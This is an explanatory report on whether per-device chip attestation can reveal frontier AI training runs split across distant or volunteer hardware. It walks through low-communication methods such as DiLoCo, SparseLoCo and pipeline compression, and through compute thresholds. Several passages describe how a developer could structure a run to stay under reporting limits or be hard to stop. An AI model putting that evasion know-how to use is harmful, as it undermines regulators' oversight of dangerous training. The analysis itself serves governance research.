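# Can per-device attestation detect frontier models trained across scattered hardware?

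## Background on training runs, compute and device records

A frontier model is an AI model near the limit of what current systems can do. Developers make one through a training run, a computation that occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The amount of computation is a rough guide to what the finished model can do, and the European Union has attached legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount. Such rules are easiest to enforce when all the chips are in one large, conspicuous facility, but engineers have found ways to spread a single run across many places, sometimes connected only by ordinary internet links. One proposed remedy is per-device attestation, in which each chip would produce signed records about itself for an inspector to check. Whether those records could reveal a large run on scattered hardware depends on how a training run works and why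 its chips are normally kept close together.

### What a training run computes

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and predicts the next token. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless, and training improves them in small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and compare its predictions with the actual next tokens. They then work back through the model (the backward pass) to calculate the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, giving the direction and rate at which the error would change if that weight increased slightly. An optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and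 the next batch begins. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of more than 110,000 such steps, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, abbreviated FLOP. (FLOP/s, the number per second, is a speed.) Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a simple estimate for models in which every weight takes part in processing every token:

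C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4N. The formula leaves out the work of comparing the tokens in a passage with one another. That omission is small as long as the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it) is well above a twelfth of the passage length. Covenant-72B has a width of 8,192 and trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, so the condition holds with plenty to spare, and its size comes out as

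6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The same formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers can work out whether the EU's AI Act applies to them. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30 per cent. It also allows a count from the hardware side: the number of chips, times the seconds of use, times each chip's peak speed, times the average share of that peak which the chips achieve. One of its worked examples uses Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and half of that achieved. At those rates a run the size of Covenant-72B would take about 267,000 chip-hours, or a thousand H100s for eleven days. (The real run used newer chips.)

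The H100 also serves as a unit of computing capacity. *AI Chip Owners*, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of who holds the world's AI chips, calculates a chip's value in H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only speed, and a small group of chips can carry out a large training run if given enough time.

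### Why large runs have stayed in one cluster

A single chip would need decades to train a large model, so developers divide the work. One common method is data parallelism, in which several full copies of the model, called replicas, train on different batches at once. After every step, each replica must send out its gradient and receive the average of all the gradients, or the copies diverge.

In that exchange, the gradient of a 72-billion-weight model takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Prime Intellect, a start-up that trains models across distant sites, puts the speed of links between such sites at 200 megabits to 100 gigabits per second, compared with up to 800 gigabits per second inside one cluster. Sending one copy of the gradient would take about a second and a half over the fastest link inside a cluster and 96 minutes over the slowest link between sites. These times are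 only indicative, because real systems use many links at once and compress what they send, but training across sites still has to make up for links that can be 4,000 times slower.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) calculate in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that chips lose a fifth of their time if a batch takes four seconds to process and one second to synchronise. If synchronising takes 60 seconds over the public internet, the chips do useful work only 6.25 per cent of the time, and the developer pays for sixteen chips to get the output of one. Adding chips worsens the problem because more data must move every second. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, moving data becomes the main constraint even for conventional clusters once a three-month run passes about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Lidin and colleagues attribute today's costly, tightly coupled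 clusters to communication at every training step. Methods that synchronise far less often made scattered training practical by removing most of the waiting.

For regulators the big cluster was a piece of luck. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early and much-cited case for regulating AI through its hardware, gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms:

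- Large installations are detectable, since they need land, permits, cooling and a great deal of electricity.
- Compute is excludable: whoever holds the chips can refuse or withdraw access to them.
- Officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- Only a few companies can make the chips.

Its example of a large cluster was 20,000 H100s drawing more than 25 megawatts. Epoch AI now follows 99 AI data centres through satellite images and permits, and the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts and has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not enough by themselves.

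A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, reflected the assumption that training happens at one large site. It required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed only if they had fast internal connections and were in a single data centre. Even for such a site, satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a model, serving customers or doing something unrelated to AI. To find that out, the regulator needs the operator's records. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also conceded in a footnote that training spread over many data centres or lower-quality chips might undermine detectability.

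### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś and colleagues propose separate names for two forms of scattered training because they raise different governance problems. Distributed training uses physically distant pools of compute under one central coordinator. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, though the distances between them are not public. Developers spread training out mainly to get enough electricity. By 2025 the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 stood at five gigawatts or more, which is hard to obtain in one place. Where the links are good, distance slows training only slightly. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 340B model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept more than 96 per cent of the speed it had measured at a single site. Companies still seem to prefer one site while they can get the power for it. In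 *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects them to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread their runs out.

Decentralised training uses hardware that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. Prime Intellect and outside contributors trained it over the internet on up to 112 H100s at 14 nodes, each a self-contained group of chips in one place. It was trained on a trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The run fits the definition imperfectly, since Prime Intellect organised it and only approved participants could join. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote. In practice, the category is distinguished by many separate parties supplying the hardware. Covenant-72B, by contrast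 with INTELLECT-1, let anyone take part and used an automatic scoring system to decide whose contributions went into the model.

The literature does not use these words consistently. The Epoch AI article on power uses "decentralized" for one company's run across a dozen of its own sites, and so does *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, a 2025 article from the AI news outlet Transformer. The inconsistency matters because a reassuring finding about one kind of run may not hold for the other.

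A single organiser who trains a model in secret knows how much compute the whole run uses and has a reason to hide it from the regulator. The main worry is compute structuring, dividing a large run into parts that each fall below a reporting limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through its chips, compares this to splitting up bank deposits to get round money-laundering rules. Each cloud provider sees only its own customer's modest job, so the full run is hard to detect unless providers share information. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on compute governance, told the publication *Transformer* that such fears were overstated. They said that only about a dozen companies owned enough hardware for a frontier run, even across all their sites, and that governments could track those companies' chip purchases. They added that cloud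 companies already keep data on heavy users, and that a secret builder would need sites and fibre-optic cables too big to hide.

Heim and Pilz's argument is persuasive for runs at the frontier, where the hardware needed keeps growing, but weaker for runs just above a fixed legal limit. By the Commission's figures for the H100, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,600 chips for 90 days, which is less than 0.2% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Companies outside Heim and Pilz's dozen also have that many chips.

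An open volunteer run, by contrast, is easy to find but may be hard to stop. Its organisers advertise it because they need contributors, so a regulator could learn of it from the news. Covenant-72B coordinated its participants through a public blockchain. But no one owns all the hardware, and perhaps no one is responsible for the total compute or can switch the run off. Kryś and colleagues describe a peer-to-peer network that some developers are aiming for, in which the remaining machines reorganise when one drops out and new ones take over its work. A regulator would then have no obvious person or organisation to order to stop.

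### One device's record and a whole run's total

A device attestation is a statement about a device's identity, software or activity that the device signs and an outsider can check. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues for hardware controls over limits on publishing models, points out that attestation can confirm which protected program a chip has started and could also help prevent covert copying of a model. But the paper accepts that full governance built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware.

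A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the threshold.

The central difficulty is that an attestation describes one device, while the threshold applies to the sum over every device in the run. An H100 that works for 90 days at half its peak speed performs about 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP. An accurate record of those 90 days would show a busy chip and a figure about 2,600 times below the EU's limit. The figure would be the same whether the chip had worked alone on a small model or had been one of thousands in a run well over the limit. Of the factors in the Commission's hardware formula,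 a chip could in principle record its own hours, its peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved, but it cannot observe the number of chips in the run from its own activity.

When a developer makes a model by merging or averaging separately trained weights, the European Commission counts the compute used for all of them, so replicas trained in ten countries and then averaged count as one model with one compute total. But applying the rule depends on someone knowing which computations belong together and being willing to say so. A company that intends to comply has that information in its own records. Otherwise, an inspector has to reconstruct it.

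Two surveys from 2026 doubt that existing mechanisms can detect frontier training on scattered hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. It identifies the strongest sceptical position as Mueller's view that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that attestation and signed certificates of a chip's workload work well in a single cluster but face structural problems when the work is spread over many nodes, some of them untrusted. That finding is about running finished models, but training has the same gap between what one node does and what the whole job does. The survey also holds that low-communication training can make each node's computing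 and network traffic indistinguishable from work unrelated to AI. This looks too strong as a general claim, because each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and running those for weeks is not an ordinary office workload.

Whether attestation can reveal a scattered run that matters therefore depends on four questions. The first is whether such runs can become large enough to produce a dangerous model. If they cannot, the gap between each device's record and the run's total compute is mostly of theoretical interest. The second is what a chip can report about its own work that an outsider has reason to believe. The third is whether an inspector can combine the reports of thousands of chips, with different owners in different countries, into the total for one run. The fourth is whether a FLOP threshold identifies the right models, since otherwise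 even a correct total would not be worth obtaining.

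## Training copies of a model over slow connections

In ordinary data parallelism the replicas exchange gradients after every step. Over home internet connections, that requirement alone would put a large model out of reach. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) does the sum for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, supposing links of 60 megabits per second between its replicas. That is a typical upload speed for a consumer. The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes

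(14.8 × 10^12) ÷ (63 × 10^6) ≈ 235,000 updates.

For each update a node would send one 32-bit number per weight and receive one back:

2 × (671 × 10^9) × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 8 days.

At eight days per update, the run would take about 5,000 years. Epoch AI also estimates that if each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest model such links could support would have about 600 million weights.

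Even if compression reduced the data 32-fold, to one bit per weight, the exchanges would take more than 150 years, so the replicas also have to communicate less often. This changes the training, because copies that learn from different data drift apart between exchanges. Most of the research has tried to determine how far they can drift before the finished model performs worse.

### Hundreds of steps between exchanges

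Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each replica train alone for hundreds of steps before it communicates at all. DiLoCo stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. It adapts federated averaging, a technique in which many devices train one model without pooling their data. One round goes as follows:

1. Every node starts from the same shared weights.
2. Each node trains its replica for H steps on its own portion of the data. It uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, and has no contact with the other nodes.
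3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the shared ones it started with. The result is its pseudo-gradient. The nodes then average their pseudo-gradients.
4. A second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

For R replicas, steps 3 and 4 are

Δ_i = θ − θ_i

Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_R) ÷ R

m′ = βm + Δ

θ′ = θ − α(Δ + βm′)

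Here θ is the list of shared weights at the start of the round, θ_i is replica i's version after its H steps, and Δ_i is its pseudo-gradient. Since Δ_i is θ minus θ_i, subtracting it moves the shared weights towards θ_i. The last two lines are the outer optimiser, which uses Nesterov momentum. The term m is a running total of past average changes, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the influence of old rounds shrinks. The outer learning rate α sets how far the shared weights move. A prime marks a value that passes to the next round.

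Suppose a weight starts a round at 0.50 and two replicas move it to 0.46 and 0.44. Their pseudo-gradients for that weight are 0.04 and 0.06, which average 0.05. If α is 1 and β is 0, the new shared value is 0.45, the average of the two replicas' values. With momentum, the weight moves further when successive rounds push it in the same direction. Douillard and colleagues chose momentum because plain averaging gave them poor results.

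The DiLoCo tests used small models of 60 to 400 million weights. In the main experiment, a model with 150 million weights first trained normally for 24,000 steps and then continued on eight nodes for 128 rounds of 500 steps. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Data parallelism, a standard way to speed up training, reached 15.30 with the same compute, data and running time, even though its replicas communicated 500 times as often. A single replica that used the same compute to make eight times as many updates in succession reached 14.72, but took eight times as long.

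Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent, and intervals shorter than 500 steps brought little further improvement. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, an exchange every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to about ten.

### Smaller bursts and less waiting

DiLoCo lowers the total traffic, but each exchange still carries the whole model in one burst while the chips are idle. Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, exchanging 8-bit values every 100 steps. According to Epoch AI, the nodes computed for about 38 minutes, then synchronised for seven, so the chips were idle for about 16 per cent of each cycle.

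In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) reduced the burst by dividing the model into fragments and sending them at different times. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each fragment contained three of them. With two fragments and an interval of 100 steps, for example, one fragment is sent at steps 100 and 200, and the other at steps 150 and 250. Each weight still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, and the total traffic stays the same, but the peak falls eightfold for a 24-layer model with eight fragments.

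The nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the updated fragment arrives a few steps later, each node blends it with its own newer version, for instance in equal parts. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss (the average prediction error) by less than 0.2 per cent. The researchers recommend a limit of five, since longer delays save hardly any more time.

Finally, they cut each value to four bits, one for its sign and three for its approximate size. Nodes convert the values back to 32 bits before adding them up, which keeps the averaging stable. The experiments showed no loss of quality from this rounding, even for models with a billion weights.

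Two replicas of a billion-weight model, trained on 250 billion tokens with all of these changes, reached a loss of 2.45, the same as with data parallelism. Traffic fell 400-fold, from 4,418 terabytes to 11. Exchanging every 100 steps cut it a hundredfold, and the smaller values cut it another fourfold. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, the run would take 8.75 hours instead of 1,097.

Douillard and colleagues also simulated models of up to 100 billion weights. Links of roughly one to five gigabits per second were enough to keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The requirement barely rises with model size, because the computing time per step grows faster than the amount of data to send. The simulation covers only the links between sites, and the largest model the team actually trained had four billion weights.

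A company with sites on different continents could use the same methods. Suppose two sites are 9,000 miles apart and connected by a link of 25 gigabits per second. By Epoch AI's method of counting, each full exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about half an hour, and plain data parallelism would still need nearly 13 years of transfers. Exchanging 4-bit values every 100 steps would bring the total transfer time below a week, and most of it could overlap with computing. A signal takes about 70 milliseconds to travel 9,000 miles through fibre, which would be a nuisance if the sites exchanged data many times a second but is irrelevant when they do so every few minutes.

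However, these refinements do not always work independently. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports using the overlap without the fragments on models with 1.5 billion weights. With a delay of five steps, training broke down after about 900 steps at an interval of 100 steps, and after about 500 at an interval of 30. The fragments apparently keep training stable as well as spreading out the traffic. Adding up the savings from several papers could therefore overestimate what a hidden run could achieve.

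### Sending one value in 64

Streaming DiLoCo still transmits something for every weight. An obvious further economy is to send only the largest changes, but when Douillard and colleagues tried it, their results became significantly worse. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, traced the trouble to the outer momentum. They suggest that it preserves the directions of the few large changes that get through, which then dominate later updates. Their method, SparseLoCo, does away with the shared momentum. Each node instead keeps a list e_i of everything it has not yet sent, a device called error feedback:

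a_i = βe_i + Δ_i

s_i = Q(Top-k(a_i))

e_i′ = a_i − s_i

θ′ = θ − α(s_1 + s_2 + … + s_R) ÷ R

The first line adds the new pseudo-gradient to the unsent remainder, which is scaled down slightly by β. Top-k then picks the k entries with the largest magnitude, and Q rounds each of them to one of four levels, which takes two bits. The node sends the result, s_i, and keeps whatever s_i leaves out, including the rounding error, for later rounds. At the researchers' setting of β = 0.95, a small change that recurs every round can build up to twenty times its size before the node sends it. The node therefore eventually sends persistent changes, even if they are small in every round.

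The error-feedback list provides much of the benefit that momentum did before. Sarfi and colleagues tested this with a model of about half a billion weights. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.760 with its outer momentum and 2.868 without it. When each replica kept its own momentum total, the loss was 2.759. When the researchers also deleted the largest entries from those totals after every exchange, the loss was 2.761. An error-feedback list loses its largest entries in the same way, because a replica removes them from the list when it sends them.

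The next table compares the methods on a model of the same size, with eight replicas and a budget of 10 billion tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo exchanged data every 15 steps. The total is the number of exchanges times the size of each message.

| Method | Exchanges | Message size | Total per replica | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
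| SparseLoCo, 3.1% of values sent | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.8% of values sent | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo, at the better of its two settings, comes within 0.01 of data parallelism with almost 900 times less traffic. Cutting traffic further begins to reduce quality.

Lidin and colleagues used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, with an exchange every 30 steps. They divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest entries from each block. An entry needs two bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, since 2^12 = 4,096. One block therefore takes

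64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072. That is the 146-fold compression which Lidin and colleagues report, and the 30 steps between exchanges multiply it to about 4,400-fold. For 72 billion weights, a message shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about two. At 60 megabits per second it would upload in under five minutes.

Downloading takes longer because each node uploads one message to an online storage service but fetches the messages of all the contributors selected for that round. With 20 contributors, each node would download about 40 gigabytes, which would take nearly an hour and a half at the same speed. The compression therefore helps most when a run has a modest number of fairly powerful nodes. A run with thousands of small nodes would need a way to combine the messages before passing them on.

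### Nodes that fail, lag or differ

In all of these methods, if one node breaks down or runs slowly, the others must wait for it at the next exchange. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026) removes this dependence. Each replica and its chips form an independent "learner", which sends fragments of its weights to a central program, the syncer. The syncer runs on ordinary processors and maintains the shared copy.

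The syncer can proceed once a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one. A learner that misses an exchange has no influence on it and continues from the shared weights when it returns.

A quorum of one could leave the syncer working with a single learner at a time, so it also allows a grace window in which others can report. The window fits into time that would otherwise go unused. If learners train for two steps while a fragment is in transit, and each step takes ten seconds, the syncer has 20 seconds in hand. Should the quorum take four seconds and the exchange six, ten remain, and the syncer can spend most of them waiting for latecomers. It then weights each learner's contribution by

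tokens × (tokens ÷ steps),

counting from the learner's last update. A learner that has processed more data counts for more, and so does one that processed it in fewer steps.

To estimate the benefit, Google DeepMind simulated large clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. In a cluster of 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. The simulations measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training. At that size, goodput was 58 per cent with data parallelism, even with software that lets training resume on the remaining chips, and 88 per cent with eight independent learners. At 2.4 million chips, it was 40 per cent with data parallelism, 80 per cent with eight learners and 86 per cent with 16.

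The real experiments were far smaller, using roughly a thousand chips to reproduce the effects of the simulated failures on training. The largest model had nine billion weights. The run with the most compute trained a five-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND formula, or half the compute of INTELLECT-1. With failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips, that model averaged 69.8 per cent on seven text benchmarks, against 69.7 for data parallelism. On image tasks it scored 58.6, against 59.4. The method evidently copes with frequent failures, but its performance in a frontier run has to be extrapolated from these smaller ones.

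Another experiment combined two generations of Google's TPU chips in one run, with four learners on each. The slowest learners were 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the team added random variation in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84 per cent. A quorum of one raised goodput to 100 per cent but lowered the model's average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100 per cent.

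Learners can also join partway through. In one test the number rose intermittently from four to as many as 16, and the run finished in 62 per cent of the original time with the same total compute. An inspector's list of the chips present at the start could therefore omit most of those that later contributed, and a search for thousands of identical chips running in step could miss a mixed group. Google's learners all belonged to the company, though, and it presumably kept track of them.

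### What quality the savings cost

Most of these papers report results close to ordinary training, but with two to eight replicas, and such results are harder to get with more. The original DiLoCo experiments used up to 64 replicas without serious deterioration, but each added replica brought its own compute and data. Going from eight replicas to 64 used eight times the compute and improved perplexity only from 15.08 to 14.95.

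Sarfi and colleagues give a clearer picture because they kept the token budget fixed. Their half-billion-weight model exchanged data every 50 steps and ended with these losses:

| Method | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo, best setting | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| SparseLoCo, one value in 64 | 2.89 | 2.92 | 3.00 |

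The best version of SparseLoCo beats DiLoCo throughout, but both methods fall further behind data parallelism as replicas are added. Sending one value in 64, as Covenant-72B did, does worse than DiLoCo in every column. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Covenant-72B, which exchanged data every 30 steps, because Sarfi and colleagues found that shorter intervals need fewer values. Still, the settings that send the least data clearly give worse results.

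Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, studied how DiLoCo performs as models grow and replicas are added. Epoch AI infers from their tables that moving from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, so an organiser would need about 50% more compute to compensate. Roughly extrapolating the trend to 10,000 nodes, far outside the range of the experiments, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute would effectively be divided by six.

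Increasing the size of the model has the opposite effect. Google DeepMind's 2026 paper reports, as Charles and colleagues did, that results improve predictably with scale, and it also finds that its method compares better with data parallelism as models get larger. Streaming DiLoCo showed a similar trend in models from 35 million to four billion weights. With an exchange every 100 steps, its loss was slightly worse than data parallelism's at the smallest size but fell a little faster as the models grew. The difference between the fitted slopes is small (−0.135 against −0.131), and both come from runs with only two replicas.

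Epoch AI's 1.5-fold penalty at eight nodes is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's report of equal quality at eight learners. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference, because benchmark averages vary by a few tenths of a point between similar runs and can hide a gap that a precise comparison of losses would reveal. Google's learners also exchanged each fragment every 24 steps, compared with every 500 in the original DiLoCo. The penalty is probably modest when only a few replicas communicate fairly often. This favours a company with a handful of large sites over a volunteer network with hundreds of small ones, even if both have the same number of chips.

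### What each node holds

Every node in these schemes must have room for a complete replica, and a replica in training takes up much more space than the finished model. AdamW stores two extra numbers for each weight. At four bytes per number, a model with 100 billion weights needs

(100 × 10^9) × 3 × 4 bytes = 1.2 terabytes

before counting the intermediate results of each step. DiLoCo adds the last shared version of the weights and the outer momentum, which raises the requirement by two-thirds. Douillard and colleagues point out that a node can keep most of the addition in the host computer's ordinary memory, since it needs only one fragment at a time. The chips themselves then need about 2 per cent more than under data parallelism.

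An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 1.2 terabytes would fill 15 of them. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 100 chips per node. A household with one graphics card therefore could not have taken part over the connection in Epoch AI's example, however well the messages were compressed. To include machines that small, an organiser has to split the model itself between nodes, as pipeline parallelism does.

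The chips within a node already divide the model among themselves. In Covenant-72B, each participant's chips split up the weights, gradients and optimiser data and exchanged what they needed over fast local connections. The node's operator has a complete working model after every round, but a single chip in a group of eight permanently stores only about an eighth of it.

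## Splitting one model so that no device holds all of it

Pipeline parallelism lets small machines take part in training by giving each node only some of the model's layers. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), a paper on training by many independent parties, describes it as the simplest way to divide a model. Data centres often split the layers themselves as well, but then all the devices that share a layer must exchange data whenever they use it, which is impractical over the internet. In a pipeline, data only has to travel from one group of layers to the next.

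### How a pipeline works and why its devices wait

A stage is a group of consecutive layers. Suppose a model has 32 layers and eight nodes take four each. The first node turns a passage of text into lists of numbers, one per token, runs them through its layers and sends the results, known as activations, to the second node. The last node predicts the next tokens and calculates the error. Gradients then travel back along the line, but the weights stay on their nodes. Each node receives a gradient that gives the effect of its activations on the error, uses it to calculate the gradients of its own weights, and sends the node before it the gradient for that node's activations.

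With a single passage in the pipeline, seven of the eight nodes would be idle at any moment. The organiser therefore sends many passages through at once, but nodes still wait while the pipeline fills and empties, and a slow stage holds up all the others. Over the internet, the transfers cause the longest waits. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, gives an example from Pluralis, a company that trains models on volunteers' hardware. The model has 7.5 billion weights, a width of 4,096 and passages of 4,096 tokens. At 32 bits per number, the activations for one passage come to

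4,096 × 4,096 × 32 ≈ 537 million bits,

which take more than five seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. If each of the 32 layers were on a separate node, the forward pass alone would spend nearly three minutes on transfers. An Nvidia 3090, a consumer graphics card, would do its share of the computing in less than a tenth of a second.

### Wider models need less bandwidth for their computing

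*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) showed that this imbalance shrinks as models get wider. In the paper's simplified pipeline, each stage multiplies an n × n table of activations by an n × n table of weights and sends on the n × n result. The multiplication takes about 2n³ operations and the result contains n² numbers, so a stage performs about 2n operations for each number it sends. The paper calls this the square-cube law.

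The same reasoning works for a language model. A layer of width d has roughly 12d² weights. In the forward pass, at two operations per weight, a stage of L layers performs

2 × 12Ld² = 24Ld²

operations per token and sends d numbers, which makes 24Ld operations per number sent. Doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computing, so a chip of a given speed can manage with half the bandwidth.

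Ryabinin and colleagues measured the effect on Nvidia V100 chips with links of 500 megabits per second. At a width of 4,096 the chips were busy 32 per cent of the time, and at 12,288, the width of GPT-3, they were busy 82 per cent of the time. A network delay of 100 milliseconds, typical between continents, lowered these figures to 15 and 60 per cent. Faster chips are idle for more of the time, because they finish sooner and then wait for the same link. The V100 dates from 2017, so a pipeline of current data-centre chips would need better connections or more compression to stay as busy.

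In SWARM, several nodes hold copies of each stage of the model, and small programs called trainers send each passage to whichever node in the next stage has the least work, rather than through a fixed pipeline. If a node disappears, the trainers use another, and nodes move to stages that are short of capacity. In the main test, 400 cloud chips that the provider could withdraw at any time trained a model for about four weeks. The model's learning curve was similar to that of ordinary training on 128 faster chips. The model had only a billion distinct weights but reused them in many layers, so it needed as much computation as a model with 13 billion.

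### Compressing what passes between stages

SWARM rounded its activations to eight bits, a quarter of their size at 32 bits. Compressing them much further is difficult, because any error in the activations goes straight into the next layer and can grow with every layer after that. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training failed when only the largest activations were sent, at 100-fold compression. Sending the rest later, as SparseLoCo does, would not help, because an activation is useless once the model has moved past the passage it belongs to.

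Their alternative, which Pluralis also calls Protocol Models, changes the model so that most of the numbers become redundant. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for every token. Ramasinghe and colleagues restrict the weights that produce these outputs so that everything the layers add lies in one small subspace. Fewer numbers are then enough to describe it, just as a point in a room needs only two coordinates instead of three if it always lies on a particular tabletop. In the main experiments the subspace had 40 dimensions, so a node could send 40 numbers per token instead of the full 4,096.

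The token's identity and its position in the passage also contribute to the list, and they do not fit into the subspace. Every node therefore stores a fixed table of these contributions. The sender subtracts them and the receiver adds them back:

z = (x − p − t)U

x = zUᵀ + p + t

Here x is the full list for one token, p the part due to its position, t the fixed part due to its identity, and z the short list that the node sends. U is a 4,096 × 40 table that describes the subspace, and Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. The receiver recovers x exactly. Gradients sent back are compressed the same way.

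Although recovery is exact, the restriction leaves the model less freedom to learn. The effect on quality seems to be small. A compressed model with 640 million weights reached a perplexity of 12.53 after about 12 billion tokens, against 12.61 for an unrestricted one. In the largest test, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, each a separate stage, on 64 Nvidia L4 chips in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia. The links ran at 60 to 350 megabits per second. Training was as fast as on the same number of chips in a single region, where the links ran at 16 gigabits per second or more. Training without compression was 13 times slower.

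### Volunteer runs and who held the weights

Pluralis first opened this method to volunteers in September 2025. More than 1,700 consumer graphics cards helped train Node0, a model with 7.5 billion weights. In Snewin's example, compression cuts each transfer from five seconds to 0.05. Unreliable nodes were a bigger problem than transfer time. Nodes with copies of the same stage have to average their gradients, and some averaged with only a tenth of the others. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports that the run processed 36.6 billion tokens, or about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND formula.

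*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the next run, in which 330 volunteer nodes helped train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. About 60 volunteers were connected at a time, each with at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and a 200-megabit link. The run used 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, half as much as INTELLECT-1. Nodes with the same stage no longer exchanged gradients at every step, but averaged 5 per cent of their weights every 20 steps, in the background.

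The model had seven stages, and volunteers could join only the middle five. A typical node in those stages waited 139 milliseconds for each piece of work and computed for 276. Its chip was busy less than half the time on average, compared with 81 per cent in the last stage, which ran on Pluralis's own well-connected machines. For the same nominal computing capacity, the run processed 63 per cent as many tokens per second as a central H100 cluster. The run's loss stayed slightly above that of a centralised run with the same compression, so the gap reflects only the effect of unreliable, mixed hardware.

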